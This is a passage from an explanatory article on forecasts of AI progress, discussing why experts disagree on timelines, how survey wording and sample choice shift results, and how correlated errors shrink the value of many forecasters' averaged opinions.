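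Others expect AI to take longer because they think the remaining problems are practical and slow to solve. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its collaborators did. It cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who described the bottleneck for coding agents as "Actually making it work." The median expert on the forecasting panel expects AGI decades from now. Narayanan also predicts a timescale of decades, but for changes in the economy.

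Much of this disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and of AI that beats nearly all professionals in 2050 could both be right if AI research is unusually easy to automate. But they are hard to reconcile if such a researcher could quickly build systems that do everything else, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

### How much agreement is worth

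Surveys are most useful for showing how widely experts disagree and how the same people change their answers to the same question. The dates they give deserve less weight, because a question's wording can move them by decades. Wording can also change what a percentage means. In the panel's first wave, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The institute at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. The two are different because an expert could predict 23 percent and still be almost certain that most of the panel would choose a different answer.

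Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. But people who publish AI research know more about AI than about nursing or plumbing, and most have no training in forecasting. The forecasters with the shortest timelines belong to a small social circle. For example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has also warned that superintelligence could come very soon.

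People who share information also make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't cancel these out. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks are worth about ten independent ones.

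The correlation is probably much higher among the people who moved their dates earlier in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source of evidence, and thezvi describes many others reacting to the same report. Few of them could fully check it, because Anthropic redacted some of the report's key findings.
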